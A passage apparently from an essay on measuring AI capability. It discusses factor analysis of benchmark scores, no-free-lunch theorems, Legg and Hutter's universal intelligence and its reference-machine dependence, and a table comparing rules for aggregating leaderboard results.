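Adding a new kind of test had more effect in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the source of the fall from 92% to 64% that Reynolds cites. That fall is weak evidence by itself because the 64% figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also added models to the analysis in order of release and measured how far the general factor turned, which indicates how much its weights on the benchmarks changed. It never turned by more than 0.57 degrees on the original four benchmarks. When the science test GPQA Diamond was included, adding one model, DeepSeek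 V3, turned it by 6.4 degrees.

Even a very strong general factor could not show how much of a job AI can do. Factor analysis uses differences between systems, so a task that they all fail has no effect on the result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) had to remove an average of 11% of the tasks in each benchmark before a similar analysis, because all 16 systems had the same result on them. Memory storage in the AGI score would also have no effect, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. The analysis could still rank the two models correctly, but it would not reflect one of their most serious weaknesses.

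### Why no weighting is neutral

If a tester gives equal weight to every possible problem to avoid favouring any task, no system can do better than any other. Suppose a system sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. Of the eight possible sequences, each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one and by 1 in another. Every method of prediction, including always predicting 0, is therefore right in exactly four of the eight.

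The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. Some methods do better in practice because real problems have patterns. A useful test must therefore weight some possible problems more than others, and the tester has to decide which.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed giving more weight to simpler problems. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

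intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected reward

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. This weighting follows the common scientific preference for simple explanations, and it doesn't depend on anyone's list of tasks. But nobody can compute the measure exactly, and Balduzzi and colleagues suggest it may give too much weight to the simplest tasks.

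The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Switching between two general-purpose machines changes the length of the shortest program by no more than the length of a translator between them. This difference doesn't matter for many theoretical purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

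Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any agent a computer can run scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different machine from the one used to define AIXI. There is no agreed definition of a "natural" reference machine that a tester could insist on.

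### What each rule leaves to its user

An employer who can weight tasks by hours or money doesn't need any of these rules to deal with copies. The rules are more useful for a public leaderboard, whose users want different things and whose tasks may overlap unnoticed. The leaderboard's operator still has to make at least one choice that affects the result.

| Rule | Opening example, before and after the copying | What the user chooses |
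|---|---|---|
| Equal average | A leads, then B leads | the list of tasks |
| Nash averaging | tie both times | which systems to include and how to scale their scores |
| Deviation ratings | tie both times | the systems, the scale and the payoffs in the game |
| Voting | tie, then B leads | how many votes each task gets and the voting rule |
| Weights shared by distance | A leads both times | how to measure the distance between tasks |
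| Item response model | the copies favour B | which results to treat as separate evidence |
| Universal intelligence | no effect, since each environment counts once | the reference machine |
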